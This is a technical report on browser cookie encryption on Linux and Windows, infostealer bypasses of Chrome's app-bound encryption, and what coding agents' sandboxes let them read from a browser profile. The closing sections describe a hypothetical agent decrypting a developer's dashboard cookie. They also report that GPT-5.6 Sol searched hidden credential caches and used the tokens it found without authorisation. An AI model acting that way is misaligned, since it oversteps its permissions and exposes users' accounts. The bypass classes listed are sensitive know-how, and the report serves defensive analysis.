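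Each encrypted value starts with a label that shows which key Chrome used: `v11` for the keyring and `v10` for the published key. (On a Mac, `v10` marks values protected by the Keychain secret, so the same label means something much weaker on Linux.)

### One method, two passwords

Chrome encrypts cookies on Linux using the same steps as on macOS. The important difference is the password passed to PBKDF2, the function that produces the key.

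For `v11`, the password is a random secret that Chrome generates and saves in the keyring as "Chrome Safe Storage". The keyring can be GNOME Keyring, the KDE desktop's KWallet or the password manager KeePassXC (Chromium, 2024).

For `v10`, the password is a short English word in the source code. A single round of PBKDF2 turns this word and a fixed salt into a 128-bit key, which is therefore the same on every installation that falls back to `v10`. Chromium's *os_crypt_linux.cc* (2016), as shipped with version 139 in August 2025, lists the key's 16 bytes instead of calculating them.

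More rounds would not help, because nobody has to guess this password. (Chrome also uses one round for `v11`, which does no harm with a random secret.)

Because the key and initialization vector are both fixed, a login cookie for `git.example` with a given value would encrypt to the same 67 bytes on every machine that uses them. A copied profile also works on other machines, unlike one from a Mac, so a backup or container image that includes a `v10` profile contains usable logins for as long as the sessions last.

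In code comments, Chromium's developers call the `v10` scheme "obfuscation" and reserve "real encryption" for the keyring. Chromium's *Linux Password Storage* describes the fallback as plain text. That slightly understates the protection, because an agent searching the home directory for strings that look like tokens won't find the cookie values by accident. The obfuscation does nothing against someone who wants them, though. An agent with only file-read access can't decrypt the values itself, but whoever receives the bytes can.

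In the `v10` case, an attacker can take over a Chromium session just by reading the file, although Somé and colleagues list this attack as needing write access. They presumably tested Chromium with a keyring, or did not treat the Linux fallback separately. The site hash that Chrome added later doesn't prevent the read-only attack, because someone who already has the key can decrypt the cookie where it is.

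### How Chrome chooses a key

In the code that Chrome used until recently, the choice went as follows:

1. Chrome checked whether a start-up option named a particular store. One possible value, "basic", means no keyring.
2. If not, it checked for a saved preference to ignore keyrings.
3. Without such a preference, it chose a store to suit the desktop environment.
4. It tried to connect to that store. If this failed, it continued without one and labelled new values `v10`.

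Chromium (2016) writes a warning to the browser's log when the chosen store fails to start, which few users would ever see.

The third step matters for people with unusual desktops. Electron's documentation for *safeStorage*, its encryption feature, lists the desktops that get GNOME's store: GNOME, Cinnamon, Deepin, Pantheon, Xfce, UKUI and Unity. KDE sessions get KWallet. A desktop that Electron doesn't recognise gets the basic store, so someone with a working keyring could still end up with the published key.

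The fourth step can fail for many reasons. Chromium's newer keyring code defines 21 kinds of failure, including a missing service, a disabled KWallet and a keyring that would not unlock. GNOME Keyring also has a bug that can make a program hang at start-up, so Chromium checks for the bug before using the keyring.

Because of these failures, one database can contain both `v10` and `v11` values. Chrome 139 effectively determined once per run whether it had a keyring. If the keyring failed on Tuesday morning, Chrome couldn't decrypt Monday's `v11` cookies, and it saved Tuesday's logins as `v10`. The user would seem to have been signed out for no reason.

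A value labeled `v11` may also be readable from the file alone, without the keyring. When decryption fails, Chromium tries again with a key derived from an empty password, and that key is in the source code too. The retry is presumably there to recover data from installations where the keyring once returned an empty secret.

### What has changed since version 139

According to Chromium's *OS Crypt Async*, a new implementation has replaced the version 139 file, which the developers had removed by August 2026. The new code changes how Chrome fetches its keys much more than it changes the keys themselves. Chromium (2024), the fallback component as of version 141, contains the same fixed 16-byte key, and Chromium (2023) still uses the same 16 spaces as the initialization vector.

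Two changes do affect old cookies. If a key is missing, the new code reports that the value may be only temporarily unavailable, so Chrome can tell a locked keyring from damaged data. The code also flags values encrypted under a key other than the preferred one, so that Chrome can re-encrypt them. After a developer sets up a keyring, `v10` cookies may therefore become `v11` cookies over time, but older copies in backups stay readable.

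The new code may also be less strict about unusual desktops. Electron describes the fallback in its newer interface as for systems "without a secret service available" and does not mention unrecognised desktops.

### Which set-ups fall back

The table shows the most likely outcome for common set-ups. Local configuration can change any of them.

| Set-up | Likely key | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own Chrome package on GNOME, KDE or Xfce | Keyring | Chrome recognises the desktop, which normally runs a keyring |
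| A minimal window manager, such as i3 or Sway | Published key | There is often no keyring running, and older versions don't recognise the desktop |
| A server without a graphical session | Published key | Nobody logs in through a screen that would start and unlock a keyring |
| A container | Published key | The container usually has no keyring and no connection to the one outside |
| A Linux browser inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows | Published key | A standard installation has no Linux desktop session |
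| A browser started by an automation tool such as Playwright or Puppeteer | Published key | These tools normally request the basic store |
| Ubuntu's Chromium package | Published key | The package has traditionally used the basic store unless the user grants it keyring access |

A browser running without a window can still use a keyring instead of the published key. A January 2026 patch from FreeBSD, an operating system that maintains its own changes to Chromium, shows this in the code for windowless browsers. On a developer's desktop, such a browser may therefore have the same protection as a visible one.

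Installing a keyring is sometimes not enough. In *How Does Obsidian Linux Find System Secret Storage?*, a user of the note-taking app Obsidian on the NixOS distribution describes constant warnings that the system had no secret storage. Installing and starting GNOME Keyring did not help.

It is unclear how many people use the published key. A Chromium usage metric records which store each installation selected and whether it worked, but the source code doesn't contain the results. Linux developers seem to be guessing too. In *Gnome-keyring dependency and chromium browsers*, a discussion on the forum of Kicksecure, a security-focused distribution, someone asks how many people use GNOME Keyring and how many applications need it. The reply is that it's difficult to know, although a secret service is "an expected part of a working Linux desktop setup".

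The fallback is probably most common in containers and on servers, where there is least to steal because browsers often run tests with throwaway accounts and automation tools usually delete their profiles afterwards. But it can also affect people who use a minimal window manager, who have their everyday logins in that browser and are quite likely to be developers who run coding agents. Automated browsers also become a problem when a developer signs in to a real account and keeps the profile for the agent's next task.

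### Who can read an unlocked keyring

A typical Linux desktop unlocks the keyring with the user's password at login and leaves it unlocked until logout. During that time, GNOME Keyring gives a secret to any program in the session that requests it over D-Bus, the message system that connects Linux desktop applications. Chrome finds its own entry by searching for attributes such as the application name `chrome`, but these attributes do not restrict which programs can read the entry.

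In the blog post *Chromium*, Zinchenko tested both cases on the browser's saved passwords. Without a keyring, the database contained `v10` values, which a short script decrypted using the published password. With a password manager acting as the keyring, the values were labelled `v11`. A separate command-line program then retrieved Chromium's secret, and the same script used it to decrypt the values. Zinchenko doesn't mention any request for approval.

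Local programs can read an unlocked GNOME keyring over D-Bus. Security researchers have treated this as a flaw, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2018-19358. GNOME's developers dispute the entry because they say untrusted programs should not be able to contact the service in the first place. Their position, which resembles Chromium's on local attackers, has a practical basis. macOS can check a program's signature before releasing a secret, but most Linux distributions give the keyring no comparable way to identify an ordinary program.

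Linux has an unlock dialog, but it unlocks the whole keyring. In *Random sign out from sync chain and from most of online accounts*, a Brave user reports that after they locked the keyring by hand, the browser asked for their password the next time it started. The same keyring held entries for Brave, Chrome and Chromium. A developer who types the password to start one browser also unlocks the other browsers' secrets, and the agent gets the same access to them.

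Some other keyrings can prompt the user about individual programs. KWallet can request approval when a new application wants to open a wallet, but it relies on the name the application supplies. KeePassXC can ask for confirmation before it releases an entry. Both are closer to the macOS prompt than GNOME's default is, but they share that prompt's weakness when the user approves a general-purpose tool.

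For an agent on a typical GNOME desktop, the combinations work out as follows:

| The agent's access | Chrome with the published key | Chrome with an unlocked keyring | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-read access | Cookie values, once someone decrypts them | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values | Cookie values |
| Command access | Cookie values | Cookie values, with no prompt | Cookie values |
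| Command access in a sandbox that blocks D-Bus but not the profile | Cookie values | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values | Cookie values |

The keyring therefore defends well against an agent that can only read files but poorly against one that can run commands. Unlike on a Mac, the user normally sees nothing when such an agent asks the keyring for Chrome's secret.

Even the protection against reading files depends on the keyring's password. GNOME Keyring normally encrypts the secrets it stores in the home directory. But some people set a blank password to avoid the unlock dialog, particularly on machines that log in automatically. GNOME Keyring then saves the secrets unencrypted, and an agent can read both the cookies and the secret that protects them.

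### Snap, Flatpak and the secret portal

Snap and Flatpak can help the system identify which program is making a request. Both can run an application in a sandbox and control which services it contacts. But they mainly restrict the packaged application, so an agent outside the sandbox can usually still open the browser's profile.

Snap can weaken cookie encryption. A sandboxed snap needs a separate permission to use the keyring, and Snap doesn't grant it automatically because it would also let the application read other programs' secrets. Ubuntu distributes Chromium as a snap, which has traditionally used the published key when it lacks this permission. The restriction protects the rest of the keyring from the browser, but any unsandboxed program that can open the cookie file can read the browser's cookies. Users who grant the permission get `v11` encryption but give up some of the keyring's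 isolation.

Flatpak also blocks access to the keyring unless the package requests it. As an alternative, it offers the secret portal, a service outside the sandbox that gives each application its own secret for encrypting its data. The portal identifies each application from its sandbox, so one Flatpak application can't get another's secret by using the other's name.

Electron recommends the portal for sandboxed applications. *libsecret*, the library that many Linux programs use to store secrets, can keep them in a file encrypted with a secret from the portal if it can't use the ordinary secret service.

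Chromium has also been adding portal support. An August 2025 FreeBSD patch includes Chromium's warning that once the browser uses the portal for encryption, the feature can't be switched off "without losing data". By January 2026, Chromium's Linux start-up code included both the portal and the ordinary keyring, according to another FreeBSD patch.

Wider use of the portal would let more sandboxed browsers avoid the published key without giving them access to every secret on the desktop. It would offer less protection against a coding agent started from an ordinary terminal, because GNOME's version of the portal keeps the applications' secrets in the user's keyring, where an unsandboxed program can request them directly. The portal's separation helps against such an agent only if the developer also sandboxes the agent and blocks its access to the keyring.

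## Chrome on Windows: DPAPI and app-bound encryption

Until July 2024, Chrome on Windows protected cookies with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), which encrypts data so that programs running as the same user can decrypt it. An agent with command access could get the cookies about as easily as from an unlocked Linux keyring. Chrome 127 added app-bound encryption, in which a privileged service releases the key only to Chrome. Malware developers found ways around the service within weeks, but a program can no longer get the key just by calling DPAPI.

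### A key that Windows unwraps for any of the user's programs

In the older design, Chrome generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts cookie values with it. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the key using Windows DPAPI and saves the wrapped key in a file called `Local State`. The file is in the user data directory, so all of a user's Chrome profiles share the key. When Chrome next starts, it uses DPAPI to decrypt the key.

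DPAPI bases its protection on the user's login credential (Google, 2024), so Windows won't unwrap the key for another user of the same computer. Someone who removes the disk or copies the files to another machine can't unwrap it either, unless they know the user's password. With the password, extracting the data offline was easy, according to *Browser Forensics in 2026*, a guide from the forensic software maker ElcomSoft.

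DPAPI ties decryption to the user's account rather than to a particular program, so malware running as the user can make the same request as the browser. Firefox's import code, published on Searchfox, reads the wrapped key from Chrome's `Local State` file and has Windows decrypt it to import the user's passwords. Windows normally shows no dialog. A coding agent that runs a script under the same account can do the same.

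### How the service decides whether to release the key

App-bound encryption still stores a wrapped key in `Local State`, but relies on a Windows service to unwrap it. Chrome's installer adds this service, which runs as SYSTEM, an account with far more power than an ordinary user's programs have. The service existed before app-bound encryption, and according to Chromium, its main job was originally to repair Chrome's updater.

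Chromium's *elevator.cc* (2018), as shipped with version 138, contains most of the service's part in creating a key:

1. Chrome generates 32 random bytes and sends them to the service.
2. The service looks up which program sent the request and where that program is installed.
3. It attaches this location to the key and encrypts the two together with DPAPI, acting as the user.
4. It encrypts the result a second time with DPAPI, acting as SYSTEM.
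5. Chrome saves the doubly wrapped key.

To get the key back, Chrome sends the wrapped version to the service, which removes both layers and returns the key if the stored location matches that of the requesting program. The user's layer still keeps out other people on the computer. The SYSTEM layer prevents an ordinary program from unwrapping the key without going through the service.

Chrome then holds the key in memory, encrypts cookies with AES-256-GCM and labels the encrypted values `v20`, according to Chromium (2024), which covers the browser's side of the design. The login cookie for `git.example` takes 79 bytes on disk: 3 for the label, 12 for a random starting input, 48 for the encrypted hash and value, and 16 for a tag used to detect tampering. Because the starting input is random, the same cookie encrypts to different bytes each time, unlike on macOS or Linux.

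Suppose an agent tries to fix the internal dashboard by running a Python script that sends Chrome's wrapped key to the service. Because the request comes from Python's folder, the service returns an error and writes a warning to the Windows log with the requesting program's location. The developer sees no dialog, so they can't click "Always Allow" by mistake, but they also won't find out that the agent tried unless someone reads the log.

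The service's checking code (Chromium, 2022) compares folders, whereas the macOS Keychain relies on a program's signature. The code ignores the program's file name and drops a version number from the end of the path, so that Chrome can still read its own cookies after an update. The published check would accept any program in Chrome's installation folder, which makes it looser than ElcomSoft's description of the key as bound to the browser's binary on disk.

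The security of the folder check therefore depends on who can write to that folder. Chromium warns developers that the check is safe only for an application installed in a trusted location such as `C:\Program Files`, where programs normally need administrator rights to add files. If the application is installed elsewhere, another program could place itself in the same folder and pass the check.

### Where Chrome still uses the older key

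Chrome doesn't use app-bound encryption everywhere. Before it encrypts anything this way, it checks the installation against a list of conditions in Chromium (2022), and if one fails, it falls back to the DPAPI key for new data. The effect on cookies that already have the stronger protection varies:

| Set-up | New cookies | Existing app-bound cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome installed for one user instead of the whole computer | DPAPI key | Unreadable |
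| A user data directory other than the default | DPAPI key | Unreadable until the user returns to the default directory |
| An administrator has turned app-bound encryption off | DPAPI key | Readable |
| A profile that roams between computers | DPAPI key | Readable if the service can still unwrap the key |
| The browser or its data on a network drive | DPAPI key | Readable if the service can still unwrap the key |

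Large organisations often use roaming profiles so that employees have the same settings on whichever computer they use. Windows can copy a user's own DPAPI secrets between computers, but not the SYSTEM secret. If Chrome used app-bound encryption with these profiles, an employee who changed computers would be logged out of every website. Google warned at launch that the feature would not work correctly with roaming profiles. Chrome now checks for them, including profiles managed by FSLogix, a Microsoft product for virtual desktops, which Windows does not report as roaming.

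Administrators can also turn the feature off with the `ApplicationBoundEncryptionEnabled` policy. At first, Chrome kept using an existing app-bound key even after an administrator did this. Chromium's *Never encrypt with app-bound if not fully supported* changed that, so new data immediately goes back to the older protection while old data stays readable. An organisation that has problems with the feature can therefore turn it off without logging everyone out.

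Developers are most likely to encounter the cases in the first two rows of the table. Automation tools often start Chrome with a separate data directory, and if a developer signs in to a real account in that browser, DPAPI alone protects the session. An agent that can run commands can then have Windows decrypt the key. Plain Chromium builds have the same weakness because Google installs the service only with Chrome. Electron's safeStorage feature also relies on DPAPI on Windows, so a workplace chat app that uses it is no better protected from an agent than Chrome was in 2023.

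### Other browsers and other data

Microsoft Edge adopted app-bound encryption almost immediately, in its version 127. McCammon and Lambert, in *Stealers evolve to bypass Google Chrome’s new app-bound encryption*, describe it as on by default in both browsers. Edge has a policy of the same name for turning it off.

Brave has it too. The evidence comes partly from malware: Downing, in *Behind a Fake Claude Code Installer*, took apart a program from 2026 that contained separate identifiers for the Chrome, Edge, Brave and Avast versions of the service. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* adds Opera and Vivaldi to the list of browsers that use the design. (Firefox does not use it.)

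Google started with cookies and planned to add passwords, payment data and other long-lived login tokens. In September 2024, the feature still covered only cookies, according to Risky Biz News' *Stealer devs bypass Chrome's new cookie protection*. By March 2026, HotHardware's *VoidStealer Malware Slips Past Chrome's Defenses And Rips Credentials At Scale* listed all three planned additions as protected. Downing's analysis at least partly fits this, since the malware recovered one app-bound key from each browser and used it on cookies, saved passwords and payment methods.

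This is a gain for passwords, which usually stay valid much longer than a session. It also means a program that gets the key gets everything at once, as on a Mac. Local storage and IndexedDB are not on Google's list.

### What the Windows logs record

Google had been working on detection before it changed the encryption. Since 2013, Chromium has asked Windows to keep an audit record whenever a program decrypts the browser's DPAPI data, and it tags that data with the browser's name. The April 2024 post explains how administrators can use this to catch a program other than the browser unwrapping the key. They need to combine several kinds of event, because none of them is enough alone:

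| Event | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4693 | That DPAPI activity took place | The program responsible and the data involved |
| 16385 | The calling program's process number and the data's tag, such as "Google Chrome" | The program's name |
| 4688 | The name and process number of each program that starts | Any link to DPAPI |
| 257 | That the app-bound service refused a program | Successful requests |

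Event 4693 always gives the ID of the Windows process that manages keys, whichever program made the request, so Microsoft added event 16385, which gives the ID of the requesting process. Matching that ID against the process starts recorded in event 4688 shows which program decrypted the key. Windows reuses process IDs, so the administrator has to use the latest matching start before the decryption.

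Google tried this with a publicly available password stealer written in Python, and `python3.exe` appeared in the logs as the program that had unwrapped Chrome's key. A coding agent's script would appear in the same way, but the logs would not show whether the developer had asked for it. Firefox's import feature would presumably trigger the same alert.

The method has two large gaps. Windows doesn't save event 16385 unless someone turns on a debugging log, which a developer working on a personal laptop is unlikely to have done, so the method mostly helps organisations that collect logs centrally. The records also identify the program only by its location, so code running inside Chrome looks like Chrome. Google recommends removing administrator rights and allowing only approved applications to run, which makes such impersonation harder.

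### How soon infostealers adapted

An earlier encryption change in Chrome 80, released in February 2020, broke several infostealers for weeks, according to Risky Biz News, and Google counted even that short interruption as a success.

The interruption in 2024 was also short. Google announced app-bound encryption on 30 July. By late September, BleepingComputer had listed six infostealers whose developers claimed to have bypassed it. Two had made the claim more than two weeks earlier, about six weeks after launch. Malware sellers' claims about their own products are unreliable, but independent researchers confirmed that two of the six, Lumma and Vidar, could take cookies from the then-current version of Chrome.

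The developers' announcements show that it had become harder to steal cookies without administrator rights or without being detected. Lumar, another of the six, first responded with a version that needed administrator rights, and later released one that did not. Lumma's developers told customers that their new method needed no such rights and was less likely to be detected. In October 2024, the researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that, according to Kaspersky, used roughly the same methods as the malware, so later attackers did not have to work them out for themselves.

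The documented bypasses fall into several broad classes:

| Class | Why the service's check doesn't stop it | What defenders may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Running with system privileges | The design doesn't try to resist a program this powerful | A request for administrator rights |
| Injecting code into the browser | The request comes from the browser's own process | One program altering another |
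| Reading the browser's memory | The browser has already decrypted the data | Often very little |
| Attaching a debugger to the browser | The browser has already received the key | A debugger attached to a browser on a machine where nobody is debugging one |
| Using the browser's remote debugging feature | The browser decrypts the cookies itself | Unusual options when the browser starts |
| Running from the browser's own folder | The location matches | Changes to the program folder |
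| Turning the feature off by policy | Chrome returns to DPAPI for new data | A changed system setting |

Google said in its announcement that it expected attackers to take the first two routes. Chromium's developers had also anticipated the folder attack in their warning about trusted locations. McCammon and Lambert report that other researchers saw it in samples of one infostealer, Metastealer. They also found a few malware samples that seemed to try the policy route, which should require administrator rights.

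*C4 Bomb*, from the security company CyberArk, belongs to a separate class because it exploits weaknesses in the encryption scheme itself. CyberArk reported its findings to Google and Microsoft before publishing them.

The debugger class appeared publicly in March 2026 with VoidStealer, an infostealer that its developers rent to other criminals. VoidStealer takes the key from memory at the moment the browser has it in readable form. According to VPNCentral's *VoidStealer uses a new debugger trick to steal Chrome’s master key*, which cites the security company Gen Digital, the method avoids both privilege escalation and code injection. Google had expected those two signs to give attackers away.

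In the autumn, Antipov (2026) reported in *CastleStealer пробил защиту Chromium* that new malware, the infostealer CastleStealer, could still get past the protection.

### What Google changed in reply

Google told BleepingComputer in September 2024 that the new behaviour was what it had expected, with attackers moving to more observable techniques such as injection and reading memory. It also said it would keep strengthening the design and work with antivirus and operating system vendors on detection. Some of the changes since then are visible in Chromium's source code.

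The first concerns an extra step in how the service wraps the key. Google's own builds apply this step before the two DPAPI layers, and its code isn't public. Chrome requests the latest version of the scheme by default, and the service can have the browser rewrap an older key, so Google can change the scheme without users losing their cookies. The source doesn't give a reason for the extra step, but it presumably makes it harder for a program with system privileges to remove the layers by following the published code.

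Chrome 144, released in January 2026, added a second interface to the service. The malware that Downing studied supported it by 24 March. Its author had mistyped the identifier for Edge, so the new interface never worked there, but the malware fell back to the old one and still recovered the key. Adding an interface like this doesn't block any malware until Google removes the old one.

A more ambitious change may be coming. The file that defines the service's interfaces (Chromium, 2018) now includes a request to start an "isolated Chrome" for the current user. If this kept the user's other programs from accessing the browser's memory, it would address injection, memory reading and debuggers together. But the file only defines the request, and doesn't show whether Google has turned the feature on or how strong the isolation is.

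Google has also restricted remote debugging, and it is promoting Device Bound Session Credentials, which aim to make a copied cookie useless elsewhere.

### Whether theft became costlier and noisier

Google said app-bound encryption was meant to make theft harder and easier to detect. It never promised that the feature would stop malware.

App-bound encryption made attackers do more work, though probably less than Google hoped. Elastic Security Labs, a security research group that tracked the response, concluded that it had "raised the bar" and that many infostealer developers had to write new code to stay competitive. Some of that code also needs upkeep, because methods that read memory depend on exactly where Chrome keeps its data, which can change between versions. But the work falls mainly on a few developers, who spread the expense across all their customers, and someone who rents VoidStealer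 doesn't need to understand the debugger to use it.

The results on detectability are more mixed. Starting a hidden browser with remote debugging leaves an obvious trace, as does asking for administrator rights. Reading memory may not: McCammon and Lambert's monitoring tools detected no activity from this method, although they did detect other behaviour by the same malware. Downing's sample put the code that deals with the service in a tiny separate program, and two standard sets of detection rules found nothing suspicious in that program.

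App-bound encryption closes the easiest route to Chrome's cookies. In a company that monitors its computers and withholds administrator rights, it also gives defenders a better chance of noticing attempts by other routes. On a developer's own laptop, those attempts are less likely to be noticed because there may be no one monitoring it. SpyCloud, which tracks stolen credentials, warns companies that an up-to-date Chrome does not prove that their sessions are safe.

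### What an agent can get

An agent with file-read access can't get replayable cookies from Chrome's store on Windows. It can copy the encrypted cookies and the wrapped key, but they are useless until Windows unwraps the key, and reading files doesn't trigger that. This was already true with DPAPI alone. App-bound encryption adds protection if the copied files reach someone who knows the user's Windows password. With DPAPI alone, that person could decrypt the cookies if the agent had also copied the user's DPAPI secrets, which are files in the home directory. With app-bound encryption, they would also need the SYSTEM secrets, which Windows keeps where ordinary programs can't read them.

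For an agent without a sandbox, the combinations work out as follows:

| The agent's access | Chrome with DPAPI only | Chrome with app-bound encryption | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-read access | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values | Cookie values |
| Command access | Cookie values, with no prompt | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values, unless the agent or a program it starts uses a bypass | Cookie values |
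| Command access from a terminal running as administrator | Cookie values, with no prompt | As above, but with the bypasses that need elevated rights also available | Cookie values |

App-bound encryption is particularly useful against an agent that overreaches while trying to finish a task. Such an agent might reasonably assume it is allowed to use a key that Windows provides on request. Getting around app-bound encryption by injecting code into the browser or attaching a debugger is much harder to mistake for ordinary troubleshooting, and a model is more likely to recognise it as bypassing a protection. On a Mac, the same agent would trigger a dialog that the developer might approve.

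The encryption protects less against malicious code that the agent runs unknowingly, because that code can include a ready-made bypass. The developers in Downing's report ran such code themselves after they searched for how to install Claude Code, clicked a sponsored result and pasted the command from a fake installation page. An agent that looks up installation instructions on the web could make the same mistake. If the developer had started the agent from an administrator's terminal, the malware would inherit administrator rights without having to request them.

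## What a coding agent can obtain from the home directory

By default, only ordinary file permissions limit Claude Code's access to a Chrome or Firefox profile, and it can still read the profile with its sandbox turned on. An agent with that access can get working logins from Firefox, but whether it can get them from Chrome depends on the operating system and on whether the agent can reach the service that protects the encryption key.

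### What three agents can read by default

Claude Code's two main controls are permission rules, which determine whether a tool may act and whether the developer has to approve it first, and a sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead. Local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent extra tools) and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) run with the developer's full access.

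A command run in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the developer has added, but it can read the whole computer apart from a few denied directories. Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so a browser profile stays readable until someone adds a rule to block it.

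Anthropic did this on purpose. Its *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code launched with reads allowed and approval required for writes, commands and network access. Users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Coding agents need to read outside the project because compilers, libraries and configuration files are often elsewhere, but very little programming work requires a browser's cookies.

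On native Windows, Claude Code runs every command without a sandbox. On macOS, Linux and WSL2, it does the same if the sandbox can't start, unless the developer has configured it to exit instead. This could easily happen on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the default security policy blocks the sandboxing tool until the user adds an exception.

Two other widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, turn their sandboxes on by default:

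| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reading outside the project | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Network access from the sandbox | Needs approval for each new domain | Off | Allowed for a list of trusted hosts; others need approval |

The Codex column combines OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* with a third-party guide, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*. Vaughan's guide explains that Codex's default modes let the agent read anywhere unless a rule denies it. Codex also has its own sandbox for native Windows. The Cursor column comes from *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a study for the security company NCC Group. Both columns describe the products in spring 2026, so details may have changed.

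Cursor's defaults protect a browser profile best, since the user has to approve access to anything outside the project. Codex relies more on blocking network access, so a malicious script it runs may be able to read Firefox's cookies but can't send them directly to an attacker. The cookies may still leave the machine in the script's output, which goes back to the model.

### Which cookies each kind of access yields

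The table combines these permissions with how each browser stores cookies. "Usable cookie" means a value that someone could replay while the session lasts, provided the site hasn't tied the session to one device. The last column assumes Claude Code with the sandbox on and its other settings at their defaults.

| Browser | File-read access | Command access | Sandboxed command, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
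| Firefox | Usable cookie | Usable cookie | Usable cookie |
| Chrome on Linux without a keyring | Usable cookie | Usable cookie | Usable cookie |
| Chrome on Linux with an unlocked GNOME keyring | Encrypted value only | Usable cookie | Depends on a service (the keyring) |
| Chrome on macOS | Encrypted value only | Depends on a prompt | Depends on a prompt |
| Chrome on Windows with DPAPI only | Encrypted value only | Usable cookie | Usable cookie, as there is no sandbox |
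| Chrome on Windows with app-bound encryption | Encrypted value only | Encrypted value only, barring a bypass | Encrypted value only, barring a bypass |
| Windows Firefox, agent in WSL2 | Usable cookie | Usable cookie | Usable cookie |
| Windows Chrome with DPAPI only, agent in WSL2 | Encrypted value only | Usable cookie | Depends on a service (the one that starts Windows programs) |
| Windows Chrome with app-bound encryption, agent in WSL2 | Encrypted value only | Encrypted value only, barring a bypass | Encrypted value only, barring a bypass |

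The first column slightly overstates what some agents can do. A file tool designed for source code may refuse to open a cookie database or may return garbled text. An agent that can also run a database program doesn't have that problem.

The sandbox in the last column mainly protects the machine against unwanted changes and limits where data can go. It protects cookies much less than its name implies. An agent that can get a usable cookie without the sandbox may still get one inside it, and in the Firefox rows the sandbox makes no difference.

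### Whether a sandboxed command can reach the key

On a Mac, a sandboxed command can probably request Chrome's secret from the Keychain. Plaskett printed the rules that Claude Code gave macOS for one sandboxed session. They allow all file reads and let commands contact the system service `com.apple.SecurityServer`, which appears to run the login keychain. If so, a sandboxed command can trigger the same dialog as an unsandboxed one. A developer who once chose "Always Allow" for Apple's `security` tool might see no dialog. Plaskett doesn't report a test of this.

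On Linux, programs usually talk to the keyring through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these sockets only if a separate filter is installed, but it will run without the filter. Without it, a sandboxed command can probably get Chrome's secret from an unlocked GNOME keyring without any dialog. If the filter is installed, the command gets only the encrypted value. Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel shows whether the filter is missing.

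It is less clear whether an ordinary sandboxed command in Codex can contact the keyring or the Keychain. OpenAI says that Codex uses the same general type of filter on Linux by default, and an optional network feature blocks Unix sockets unless a rule permits them, but neither fact is enough to tell.

### A Windows browser seen from WSL2

Anthropic advises Windows users to run Claude Code inside WSL2 if they want its sandbox. But WSL2 normally makes the Windows drive available to Linux programs under `/mnt/c`, so an agent inside WSL2 can usually open the Windows browser's profile. By default, the sandbox lets the agent read the whole computer, which presumably includes that drive. Moving the agent into WSL2 therefore does not hide the cookies of a developer who uses Firefox on Windows.

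To read Chrome's cookies, an agent in WSL2 needs the decryption key as well as the cookie file. Linux programs can't call DPAPI directly, but WSL2 lets them start Windows programs, which run under the developer's Windows account. Such a program can use DPAPI to unwrap Chrome's older type of key, just as an agent running on Windows could. App-bound encryption still blocks the request because it doesn't come from Chrome.

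WSL2 passes these launches to Windows through a Unix socket, so the optional filter, if installed, also stops sandboxed commands from starting Windows programs. Some developers will want to allow such launches, for example to open a file in a Windows editor. Claude Code's setting for this, `allowAllUnixSockets`, opens every Unix socket, which also exposes any Linux keyring inside WSL2.

### One session on a Linux laptop

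Suppose a developer uses Chrome on a GNOME laptop. The keyring unlocked when they logged in this morning, and their Chrome session for the company's internal dashboard expires in 11 days. After lunch, they start Claude Code in the dashboard's project folder with the default settings and ask why one chart is blank on the live site.

The agent requests the page and gets a login screen. It finds no test account in the project. A careful agent would explain that it can't log in and ask for help, but an overeager one might look for a login elsewhere, such as in the browser profile, which is in its default location.

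With only file access, the agent can see that Chrome has a current cookie for the dashboard and read the cookie's name. The value is encrypted, so the agent cannot use the cookie to access the site.

With command access, a coding agent could write a script that reads Chrome's secret from the keyring. In manual permission mode, the developer sees the script and has to approve it. This approval request is the only warning, because GNOME Keyring shows no dialog of its own, and someone who has approved twenty commands that day may not notice that this one concerns the keyring. In auto mode, a second model reviews the command. Anthropic estimates that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. A third mode runs the script without these checks.

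Turning on the sandbox can make this attempt harder to notice. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the sandbox is supposed to contain them. If the socket filter is missing, the script can probably read the cookie store, get the secret and decrypt the cookie. The agent could then log in to the dashboard as the developer without another prompt, because the developer would have approved the dashboard's address when the agent first requested the page, and that approval lasts for the session.

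If the filter is installed, the request to the keyring fails. Claude may then propose rerunning the script outside the sandbox, and in manual mode the developer gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed". A strict mode removes this retry.

### What agents have done with credentials they found

The clearest known case involved access tokens. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, reports that it tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running on a remote machine. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to that machine and restarted the job. It had found the tokens by searching hidden credential caches, and the user had not authorised it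 to look for them or move them.

This case is similar to the dashboard example. The model needed a login to finish the task, found one in a hidden folder it had permission to open, and treated that permission as sufficient to use the login.

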